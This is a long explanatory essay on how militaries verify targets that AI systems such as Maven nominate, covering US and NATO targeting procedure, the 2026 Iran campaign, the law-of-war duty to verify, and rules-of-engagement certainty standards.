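# Human verification of machine-generated military targets, and how much unverified targeting is acceptable

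## How a machine-generated target becomes a strike

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order, and with what weapon. For most of its history, people did all of this, using photographs, intercepted messages and agents' reports. In 2017 the US Department of Defense began using machine learning to sort drone footage, and armed forces have since given software more of the work. Programs now identify vehicles and buildings in images, combine reports from many sensors, and propose ranked lists of targets. They propose targets faster than staff can examine them, so soldiers, lawyers and researchers now argue over how much human checking these targets need.

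Nominating a target means proposing a person, object or place for attack. Verifying it means establishing from evidence that this particular person or object is a lawful target. Approval is the authorised person's decision to attack, and an officer can approve a target that nobody has verified. A target is unverified if no person has examined any evidence beyond the machine's own output before the weapon lands.

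### A planned target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services, sets out the American procedure as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the result. Some of these phases can run at the same time.

Suppose satellite images show a warehouse where trucks seem to unload missile parts. An analyst or a program nominates it as a target. Staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on the building, and add to it until the folder meets a set standard. They then put the warehouse on a list of candidates.

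Agencies outside the command may then vet the target, which means checking the intelligence on whether the building really has the function listed in the folder. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional. They intend it for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily have mischaracterised, or that may serve civilians as well as the military, and they advise against vetting every target because that "significantly strains" the agencies' capacity. The shortage of reviewers was therefore already written into official doctrine in 2018, well before the present systems. The commander may attack a target even if the agencies doubt it.

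Validation is a separate check of whether attacking the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when, against whom and with whose approval it may use force. A board normally decides. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Schools, hospitals and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list, which staff are supposed to update continuously. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, validation continues until the strike or until someone drops the target, which matters because a warehouse can change tenants.

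The next step is approval. The air, land and naval parts of the force propose validated targets for the coming period, and staff merge them into one ranked list. The commander accepts, rejects or amends that list, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan. A commander who approves a list of several hundred targets has made a real decision about each of them, but has not personally looked at the evidence for each and relies on whatever checking happened lower down.

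Specialists choose a weapon that will do the required damage to the building ("weaponeering") and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Orders go out to the units, whose own planners should check the coordinates again. After the strike, assessors ask whether the weapon hit, whether the warehouse still works and how its loss affected the wider missile force, and they may recommend a second attack. Defense One (2026) described much the same chain at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. The command's intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and compiles the no-strike lists, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.

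### A target that appears during the operation

All of that is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets known in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find, or decide to attack, while an operation is under way, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target, and staff can identify a building as a target at an hour's notice.

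For example, if a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel, the manual divides the response into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects the vehicle. Operators point more sensors at it to confirm what it is and its exact location, then keep it in view. In the "target" step, operations staff validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain a decision. Then a unit fires, and someone makes a first estimate of the damage.

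A dynamic target is subject to the same legal tests as the warehouse and, on paper, the same standard of diligence. Staff have less time, though, and the Joint Chiefs accept that they may know less about the target before they attack it. An aircraft that carries both cameras and missiles can take a target through nearly the whole sequence alone, with what the manual describes as a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". These steps are the only examination a launcher gets if nobody had it on file, whereas a planned target goes through them on the day of the strike to confirm earlier decisions.

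Dynamic targets also include those that staff validated earlier but left off the day's schedule. Someone may have studied such a target at length months before.

### What the software does

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 effort to find militants' hideouts in drone video. The system had more than 100,000 users in the Pentagon's workforce by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

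Maven's oldest function is detecting objects. Engineers train a model on labelled images, and the model then labels regions of new images and scores how closely the pixels in each region resemble its examples. A high score for "truck" does not show who owns the truck or what is in it. Its second function is merging data. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems.

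Maven produces proposals from that picture. After the Pentagon connected Anthropic's language model Claude to it in late 2024, commanders could ask for lists of radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others in its place. Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and suggests a route of attack and munitions. Klare writes that after the strike it can review the damage reports and draw up a new list, all within minutes. The language models do a lot of this work. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that US military users went through 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) a day.

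Some targeting software also scores people. It compares a person's contacts, movements or communications with those of known fighters and produces a rating, as Israel's Lavender did in Gaza. An analyst or a program can recognise a launcher by its appearance but has to infer whether a person belongs to an armed group.

Software now helps with nomination, ranking, weapon matching and damage assessment, but officials say it does not decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Defense One likewise reported that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. An officer who accepts a ranked list with a click has made the final decision, but these assurances about approval don't specify what evidence the officer looked at first.

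### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Officially, Maven is a decision-support system that informs or recommends an attack but does not itself apply force. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a definition in which a human expert can accept or reject the algorithm's suggestions. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-equipped sensor detects movement. Another retired officer in the same article described the landmine as a crude precursor, since it cannot easily be recalled or tell friend from foe.

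The two kinds of system are clearly different in engineering terms, because in one a person has to act before a strike can happen. The difference is less clear as a safeguard. The same detection model could serve in either, and if the person who must act has neither the time nor the information to refuse, both will tend to strike the same things. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike from AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which depends on what people do with the system and can't be settled by its design alone.

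### Why review became the bottleneck

Stanley (2026) testified to Congress in May 2026 that in Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts had sifted drone footage by hand, so "scaling operations meant scaling people". He said Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

Some years before the Iran war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with about 20 people the work that had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the usual example, and Kahn and colleagues and CSET both cite it. The comparison measures output per person, but it does not show how many of the 2,000 had been catching mistakes. If a fair number were, using fewer people also removed some checks.

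US forces then applied this capacity on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), which quotes Cooper calling the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the first day at ten times what was possible before Maven. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless the tenfold figure assumes a much smaller staff than the 2003 force had. The lower figure is probably the safer guide to how much the number of strikes has grown.

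CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the same round number for "38 days of major combat operation", according to Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran, says U.S. is ‘hanging around’* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed 800 targets for the last night before the ceasefire, which came after the fact sheet, so 13,000 is best read as a minimum.

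Caine also said that more than 4,000 of the targets, or roughly three in ten, were dynamic. That figure is less certain than the total because it comes from a wire report of his briefing, carried by LatestLY, and Central Command's fact sheet lists types of target without counting dynamic ones separately. An increase in dynamic strikes is plausible, though. In NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says*, Caine links the increase to US control of the air, which let aircraft attack from inside Iranian airspace.

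One officer who personally approved each of the first day's 1,000 targets, without sleeping, would have had about 86 seconds for each. If analysts instead spent half an hour on each target, the work would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a twelve-hour shift. A campaign with more than 50,000 personnel might be able to supply that many, even if qualified analysts are scarce and each target needs more than one kind of check. Staff can also check planned targets long before the war starts, but those checks can go out of date. The strike on a school in Minab, on a site that had once belonged to a military base, made that risk hard to ignore.

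Time is shortest for dynamic targets. Four thousand in 38 days averages one every 14 minutes around the clock, and many would have come in bursts. Extra analysts can work through a queue, but a launcher may move before they reach it. When software cuts the time needed to find a target and pair it with a weapon from hours to seconds, human examination becomes the slowest remaining step, and commanders feel pressure to shorten it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein, said that forces are using the systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

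A commander could respond by slowing the strikes, hiring more reviewers, reviewing each target more quickly, or letting some through without review. The defensible options may differ for a warehouse that has been on file for years, a launcher in open desert, and a man a program has rated as a likely fighter. They also depend on whether the reviewer sees the underlying evidence or only the machine's label and score. Which steps between nomination and strike must a person check, for which targets, and how thoroughly?

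## What the law of war requires by way of verification

The law of war has no separate rule for targets that software proposes. The rule for every target comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its target is a military objective, not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must do the same to verify that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack.

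The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the duty still applies to them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as legally required. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, lists the duty as Rule 16 in its study of customary law.

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally qualifies by its nature, but the warehouse from the previous section qualifies only by its use, so it stops being a lawful target once the missile parts are gone and a furniture dealer has moved in. People can change status even faster. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from wounds gains protection at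 once, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

### What "feasible" means

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) traces the standard to an argument among the states that drafted the Protocol. One draft required attackers to "ensure" that their objectives were military. The British delegation objected that this created an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the Belgians distinguished a duty to achieve a result from a duty to use the proper means. The conference settled on the second kind. Whether an attacker has broken this particular rule therefore depends on whether they did everything feasible to check the target, not on whether they hit a school or a barracks.

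The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Britain, Canada, Germany and others declared the same understanding when they ratified the Protocol. The military circumstances include the danger to troops sent for a closer look and competing demands on scarce drones and analysts.

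The standard is flexible, but it does impose some requirements. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. On that view, a commander who has cut the intelligence staff can't use the lack of staff as an excuse for not checking targets.

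The duty to verify targets also falls on people well below the commander. Switzerland and Austria argued at the drafting conference that only senior levels could realistically bear it, but most states have since interpreted it more broadly. Under the British manual, everyone who has any discretion over how to carry out an attack is responsible, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. By that test, an officer who is allowed to reject a target on a machine's ranked list shares the duty.

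Verification also concerns the particular thing that the weapon will hit. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Articles of War, 2026), a shorter version of his argument, Sari points out that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that this doesn't establish whether the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who tried to justify attacks by the military character of whole zones. The appeals judges insisted on examining who or what each attack had targeted.

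The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target on sufficiently current intelligence, even after it is on an approved target list.

Article 57(2)(b) separately requires attackers to cancel or suspend a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the strike would harm civilians excessively. The drafters gave those who launch an attack their own obligations because the planners' observations may be partly wrong and circumstances may change before the strike. This duty is hard to perform with an unattended weapon, since a mistake can't become apparent if nobody is watching and the weapon's sensors can't detect it. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to let a user monitor and deactivate them in time.

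### When there is doubt

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. These rules are especially important for software that rates people as likely fighters or houses as likely command posts, because its output is a probability and some doubt nearly always remains. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol calls on attackers to seek more information even in cases of "slight doubt". Many lawyers reject that as unrealistic in war, and states disagree over how much doubt should rule out an attack, which the next section discusses.

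The US Defense Department long opposed a presumption of civilian status. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) quotes its reasoning from the earlier version of the department's Law of War Manual. The department feared that a presumption could encourage defenders to stop separating military objectives from civilians, and that irregular fighters would exploit it, putting civilians in more danger.

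The Department of Defense changed its position in July 2023. Under its revised Manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" until the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is wider than the treaty's in one respect, because it covers all objects, not only those that normally serve civilians. It doesn't specify how strongly the information must indicate a military objective. The first feasible precaution listed in the revised Manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. When the department announced the change, it stressed that the law still lets commanders act on good-faith assessments of what they know and "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts.

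Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. Michael Meier, an adviser to the Army's top lawyer, wrote that the presumption "already reflects U.S. practice". *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, another post in the same Articles of War series, questioned the doctrine he cited as evidence. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, judged the revisions significant as legal interpretation but confusing to implement.

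The presumption also depends on people to apply it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", whose job was to limit harm to civilians. Sari still cited the 2023 text as the department's Manual in August 2026, so the rule seems to remain in place even though some of the staff who helped to apply it have been removed.

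### The four elements of verification

Sari divides the verification required by Article 57 into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses its reliability, and decides whether the facts make the target a military objective in law. The last step, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that what is about to be hit is what those facts describe. Article 57 treats verification as a single act, and Sari derives the steps from the treaty's wording, its drafting history and national practice. The Danish manual, for example, calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. The Norwegian manual requires the planners of an attack on a person to locate "the right person".

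The share of the work a machine could do differs between two cases. In the first, a decision-support system proposes the warehouse to a targeting staff. In the second, a crew launches a weapon to find and destroy self-propelled guns in a given area, without knowing where any of them are.

| Element | Software that proposes a building | Weapon that searches for a type of vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
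| Gathering information | The machine can do most of this by merging images, intercepts and reports. | People study the area and the vehicle type before launch. The weapon's sensor supplies the rest. |
| Assessing reliability | The machine can do part of this by comparing sources and flagging old ones. It is poor at judging whether a source is credible. | The machine scores how closely each object matches the profile. People set the required score in advance. |
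| Legal characterisation | A person does this. The machine can attach a label, but the building's status depends on its present use and the military situation. | People decide before launch that this type of vehicle is a military objective. The machine applies their decision. |
| Individuation | Either can do this. Staff can match the building to the file, and a guided weapon can match the image. | The machine has to do this, because no person has picked out a particular vehicle. |

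The entry for reliability in the first case needs qualification. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks whether a flagged telephone number is at a given address before it alerts an analyst. Agreement between two sources is useful if they are independent, but it adds nothing if both derive from the same old record. The software is itself a source. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as that of the intelligence, since the system filters what the analyst sees. This follows fairly directly from Sari's second element. An officer who doesn't know how often the system mislabels warehouses can't tell how much weight to give its label. The officer need not test the system personally, but someone in the force must have tested it under similar conditions.

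People can also leave the legal judgment to the machine without intending to. An analyst can decide whether the warehouse is a military objective from recent images of it and an account of what the trucks carried. If the analyst sees only the words "missile storage" and a score, they can accept or reject the machine's classification, but they have no facts to apply the law to.

The main difficulty with a weapon that searches for its own targets is that the features it senses may not match the legal category. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. The signal also defines the target category, so very little judgement remains. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera that recognises targets from visual characteristics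 learned in advance. Operators normally assign each bomb a particular target, but Sari considers a version that would search an area for itself. It would rely on features such as shape, which are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. If it kept learning during the mission and changed its target profile, it would partly change the category that people had approved.

The type of vehicle also matters. A self-propelled gun is a military objective by nature, so a decision made before launch will probably still hold an hour later. The ICRC contrasts such guns with ordinary utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon programmed to strike those trucks could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Even the right truck is a lawful target only while the enemy's forces are using it, and its outline doesn't change when they stop.

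### Must people finish verifying before launch?

A person has chosen the warehouse, so staff can complete all four elements before anyone fires. The crew launches the searching weapon before there is a particular vehicle to verify, and the ICRC and Sari draw opposite conclusions from this.

The ICRC holds that machines can carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. These determinations, including whether an object is a military objective, "cannot be delegated to machine processes". An autonomous weapon, by definition, selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation, so in the ICRC's view people must make all the legal assessments before activation, and each attack begins at that moment. It finds support in the law on mines, where several of the rules for attacks apply from the time someone lays the mine. At activation, the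 user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation. That is realistic only under tight limits on targets, space and time, and the ICRC is urging governments to put such limits into a treaty.

The treaty's wording gives the first premise some support, since it places the duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Sari answers that this leaves open which tools they may use to perform it, and he seems to be right. An officer who relies on radar to identify an aircraft is still the one performing the duty. Sari also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate technical tasks from legal ones. When a sensor matches a vehicle to a stored profile, it gathers information and assesses its reliability, and both are parts of the legal duty.

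The ICRC's premise holds up well for people and for objects whose status depends on how someone is using them, but it is too broad as a rule for every kind of target. Recognising a hostile radar takes little legal judgement once people have decided that such radars are targets. The ICRC gives the contrasting example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he is stealing for himself but loses it, for as long as he takes part in hostilities, if he is stealing to help the enemy, and a camera would record the same movements in both cases.

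The second premise does not fully support the ICRC's conclusion. A weapon that can act without human intervention may still allow it, and the ICRC itself notes that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. People can therefore keep assessing targets after these weapons are launched. They have to make all their judgements before launch only when a weapon cannot be recalled or stopped afterwards.

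Sari's own argument rests on the premise that the duty to verify attaches to a specific object, a premise supported by the treaty's wording and the tribunal's judgments. A searching weapon has no specific target when someone activates it, so the user can't complete the duty then. The duty continues until the weapon has found its target, and the machine must perform whatever remains. He adds that the ICRC's own paper calls for information-gathering up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. If the attack begins at activation, the machine must gather some of that information.

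He adds that if only people could make legal determinations, and individual targets could be singled out only after a weapon was activated, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the rest.

This last step is weaker than it looks. Suppose a navy activates a weapon for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea where it has established that the only vessels are enemy warships. The user has not chosen a particular ship, but has checked everything the weapon could hit and can judge each possible strike in advance. The ICRC would allow roughly this kind of use. Sari can fairly reply that a ferry might enter the area later, and that the weapon would then have to tell it from a warship. But in a closed enough setting, the machine has little left to verify.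 Sari's account fits better as the area grows, the period lengthens or civilian traffic increases.

Sari's other premise is that Article 57 does not require people to perform any of these tasks. Some lawyers object that the presumptions of civilian status depend on doubt, which is a human state of mind. He replies that a weapon applies them if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if the confidence score measures doubt about whether the target is civilian. A weapon can identify a certain type of truck with 99 per cent confidence without establishing whether soldiers or a family are inside.

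Even if Sari is right, such weapons could do only a limited amount on their own. Applying the rule against excessive civilian harm also requires knowing the specific target and its surroundings, and he reports that nearly everyone agrees machines can't yet weigh that harm against the military advantage. After finding a target, the weapon would have to send its sensor data to a person and let them decide, or call off the strike whenever it might harm civilians or their property. An unsupervised weapon would therefore have little it could attack in a city, which is close to what the ICRC wants.

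### Does a person have to check each target?

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target. It leaves open how people and machines divide that work, and on the better reading it does not in itself require a human to check each target. It does not permit a force to exempt a share of its targets from verification.

The ICRC wants a person to determine the lawfulness of every attack. For an autonomous weapon, though, it would accept an assessment made in advance that covers all the possible strikes, without anyone looking at each target. Governments have not settled the question. The draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must make the assessment or only that a person must be responsible for it.

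In practice, the feasibility standard will often still require a human check. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the duty to verify requires human involvement if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. The ICRC makes a similar point about the choice of weapons, which is that an attacker may have to use another weapon if it would allow human intervention before the strike and so reduce civilian harm.

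A commander who wants to leave people out of verification therefore has to show that the machine can verify the target to the level of certainty the law requires, and that the military disadvantage of involving a person outweighs the protection that person would add. Both are easy to show for the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980. An incoming missile is plainly military, and it might hit the ship before a sailor could finish studying it. The second condition is very hard to meet for a warehouse that has been on file for a year, because a person has had time to check it. Most targets on a decision-support system's list are probably more like the warehouse, since the system passes them to people who have not yet launched an attack.

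### Better tools and spare time

Both change what is feasible, and usually they raise the standard. If a platform can bring up last week's image of a building in seconds, looking at that image is feasible, even if it would have taken a day in 1991. Gbele applies this reasoning to the school in Minab, arguing that because journalists identified it as a civilian building from open sources, the US military could presumably have done the same. Her inference is sound but limited, because the journalists knew which building to look at, while the military had thousands to check. Their work suggests that checking any one building took little effort, so checking them all was mostly a matter of staffing.

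According to Sari, the standard calls for systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available. If a program tells self-propelled guns from lorries more reliably than a tired analyst does, a commander who has the program may be obliged to use it. If the program and the analyst together catch more mistakes than either alone, and there is time for both, the commander should use both. Some lawyers also argue that states must develop the means to gather information in proportion to their resources, which would require more of the United States than of a poor country.

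How much verification the law requires also depends on the time available. A commander with a week before attacking a warehouse can order a fresh image and have a second analyst and a lawyer review the file. A mobile launcher may fire or escape if the attack is delayed by even ten minutes, and that risk counts as a military consideration.

Time pressure is harder to assess when the attacker has created it. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon can't itself justify skipping precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. By the same reasoning, a force that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day can't cite the pace alone as its excuse for not examining them. It would need a military reason for the pace. It may well have one, such as destroying air defences before their crews disperse, but that reason would not apply to every warehouse on the list, least of all those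 that staff could have examined before the war began.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn that as armed forces get used to working at the speed of their software, people may come to judge what is "feasible" or "reasonable" by that speed, and excuse more civilian harm as honest error. They present this as a risk rather than as something courts have already done. The risk is plausible because the definition of feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, which include the speed of the campaign. But the definition also takes in any faster means of checking that the software provides, so a force that cites its new speed should have to explain why it used none of the time saved for verification.

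A commander can meet the duty to take feasible steps to verify targets without giving every target the same attention. Analysts are scarce, and the law allows commanders to take competing demands on them into account. Spending an hour on a building that used to be a clinic and a minute on a transmitting radar may well satisfy the duty, where spending half an hour on each would not.

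## How certain an attacker must be under rules of engagement

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how certain they must be. Armed forces address this in their rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, explains that commanders base these rules on the law, national policy and the needs of the mission. The rules can therefore be stricter than the law. For example, a government may forbid attacks on certain lawful targets because it fears escalation or bad publicity.

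The Army's lawyers want rules that soldiers can remember under stress, so they advise against restating the law of war or using heavily qualified language. Such rules are hard to write well because, as Carswell argues in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, treaty and customary law do not translate easily into coherent operational guidance.

The US standing rules date from 2005 and were still current in 2020. They are permissive, meaning a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or kept the decision for a higher level. A commander may add restrictions, such as requiring a second source of intelligence for every building, but must notify the Secretary of Defense if they tighten rules the Secretary approved.

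### Positive identification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US ground troops carried a card that required positive identification before they fired. The card defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Soldiers without positive identification were to ask the next higher commander for a decision.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) also uses the phrase "reasonable certainty", and divides positive identification into identifying a target's function and identifying its location. For the warehouse, someone has to establish that it stores missile parts and that it is the building at the given coordinates. A pilot who matches the roof to a photograph has confirmed only the location. According to Sari in Articles of War, operators must obtain positive identification immediately before the attack, to confirm that they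 are about to strike the validated target. On a planned mission, they will usually have to rely on the target file for the building's function.

Neither definition gives a figure. The war crimes judges in the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić used a similarly open test. They asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn wants the law to address how much information a commander needs. He borrows from US constitutional law on searches, where what counts as reasonable depends on context.

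A machine can make the identification for at least some targets. NATO's definition accepts visual recognition, electronic support systems, identification friend or foe (a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically), "other physics-based identification techniques" or biometric devices. C-UAS Hub's *Positive Identification* reproduces a nearly identical list used by US Army air defenders. The methods are alternatives, so the wording doesn't require a person to see the target. That makes sense for a missile crew whose target is far beyond visual range.

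Any identification method must provide reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective. The signal of a known air-defence radar is almost enough by itself. A fingerprint match shows who someone is, but not whether he belongs to an armed group. An aircraft that fails to answer a radio challenge may be an airliner. None of these published texts treats a machine's identification as sufficient for every kind of target, or equates a classifier's score with reasonable certainty. They don't rule out relying on either, although national policies on AI add conditions.

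### Self-defence, dynamic and planned attacks

Under the US rules for self-defence, a unit may respond to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. It does not have to establish whether the attacker belongs to an enemy army. A soldier of any rank may judge whether force is imminent, based on the facts known at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

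Under the standing rules of engagement, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form, forces must identify an unknown aircraft near defended airspace "by any means available", including radio calls, flight plans and electronic interrogation. If they can, they should send a pilot to look at it. They should also consider that the crew may be lost, in distress or under a hijacker's control.

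These means of identification can conflict, and a rule that allows any of them doesn't specify which one a crew should believe. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members because of their status, without waiting for a hostile act, unless they are surrendering or out of action. This rule probably covers most targets that software nominates, since the software is mainly used to find things to attack. Troops acting in self-defence have some evidence from the other side's behaviour, but the case for attacking a man asleep at home rests entirely on his classification as a member of the hostile force.

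NATO distinguishes planned from dynamic attacks mainly by how much of the ordinary process staff complete in advance.

| Type of attack | What justifies it | Who decides | What staff check first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-defence | A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent | Normally the unit commander or the individual under threat | Whatever time allows |
| Dynamic | The target threatens the force or mission and meets the commander's criteria | A commander with authority to engage that kind of target | Any development and validation still missing |
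| Planned | The target is on a validated and prioritised list | The joint commander approves the list | The quality of the intelligence, the law, the rules and the commander's aims |

NATO also recognises "combat engagement", an attack outside self-defence that is too immediate for either targeting process but is still subject to the law and the rules of engagement. NATO accepts that commanders may have to take more risk for some urgent targets. The published definition of positive identification is the same for all these targets, so any difference in required certainty between a launcher and a warehouse must come from the orders for a particular operation.

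### Who approves, how many sources, and for how long

NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as an enemy's air defences. Commanders then receive authority to engage particular kinds of target. They may delegate this authority if their orders allow, taking into account the target type, the weapon and the expected collateral damage. Sensitive targets need approval at NATO's strategic level or from a national government.

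A strike expected to kill civilians can also require approval from a more senior official. *The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that air commanders in the invasion of Iraq had needed the defence secretary's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

These limits are a poor safeguard against mistaken identity. If a file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, staff may count the people inside as soldiers, so the estimate of civilian deaths is too low and the decision stays with a junior commander. The 2003 card was better in one respect, because it required soldiers to go to a superior when they lacked positive identification, although this only helps if they know they lack it.

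None of these texts specifies how many independent sources a target needs. NATO requires validation to cover the accuracy and credibility of the sources, and the *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* notes that combining several sources lets an analyst decide with reasonable certainty. A fixed number of sources would be easy to enforce, but it wouldn't guarantee a fixed level of certainty, because certainty also depends on what share of the buildings under review are military. Suppose each source is right four times out of five, whether the building is military or civilian. If half the buildings are military, a building that two independent sources report as military is 94 per cent likely to be military. If only one in ten is military, the likelihood falls to 64 per cent.

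The published rules also leave open how long a target stays valid. Like the US Air Force, NATO treats validation as a continuing task, and its standards for selecting targets also cover when a sensor acquired them. A restriction on a target must have a stated duration, but unrestricted targets have no general expiry date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) contains detailed requirements for target folders and a sample checklist. *Target Development* (Aftergood, 2016) cites the manual's warning that a lack of "due diligence" can have negative strategic repercussions.

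### Near certainty

The US government adopted a stricter standard for some drone strikes and other counterterrorism operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released* reported that President Obama's May 2013 policy required "near certainty" about the target's identity and "near certainty" that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Operational plans went through legal review and National Security Council committees before reaching the president, according to the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance*.

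The two requirements address different mistakes. A drone crew may be almost sure that the man who entered a house is the person on the list without knowing who else is inside. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* makes the same distinction and describes a reported Trump administration standard that required only reasonable certainty about the specific target. It concludes that the minimum certainty international law requires varies with conditions on the ground and may be higher outside areas of active hostilities. The White House (2017) said that the United States often holds itself to stricter standards than the law requires.

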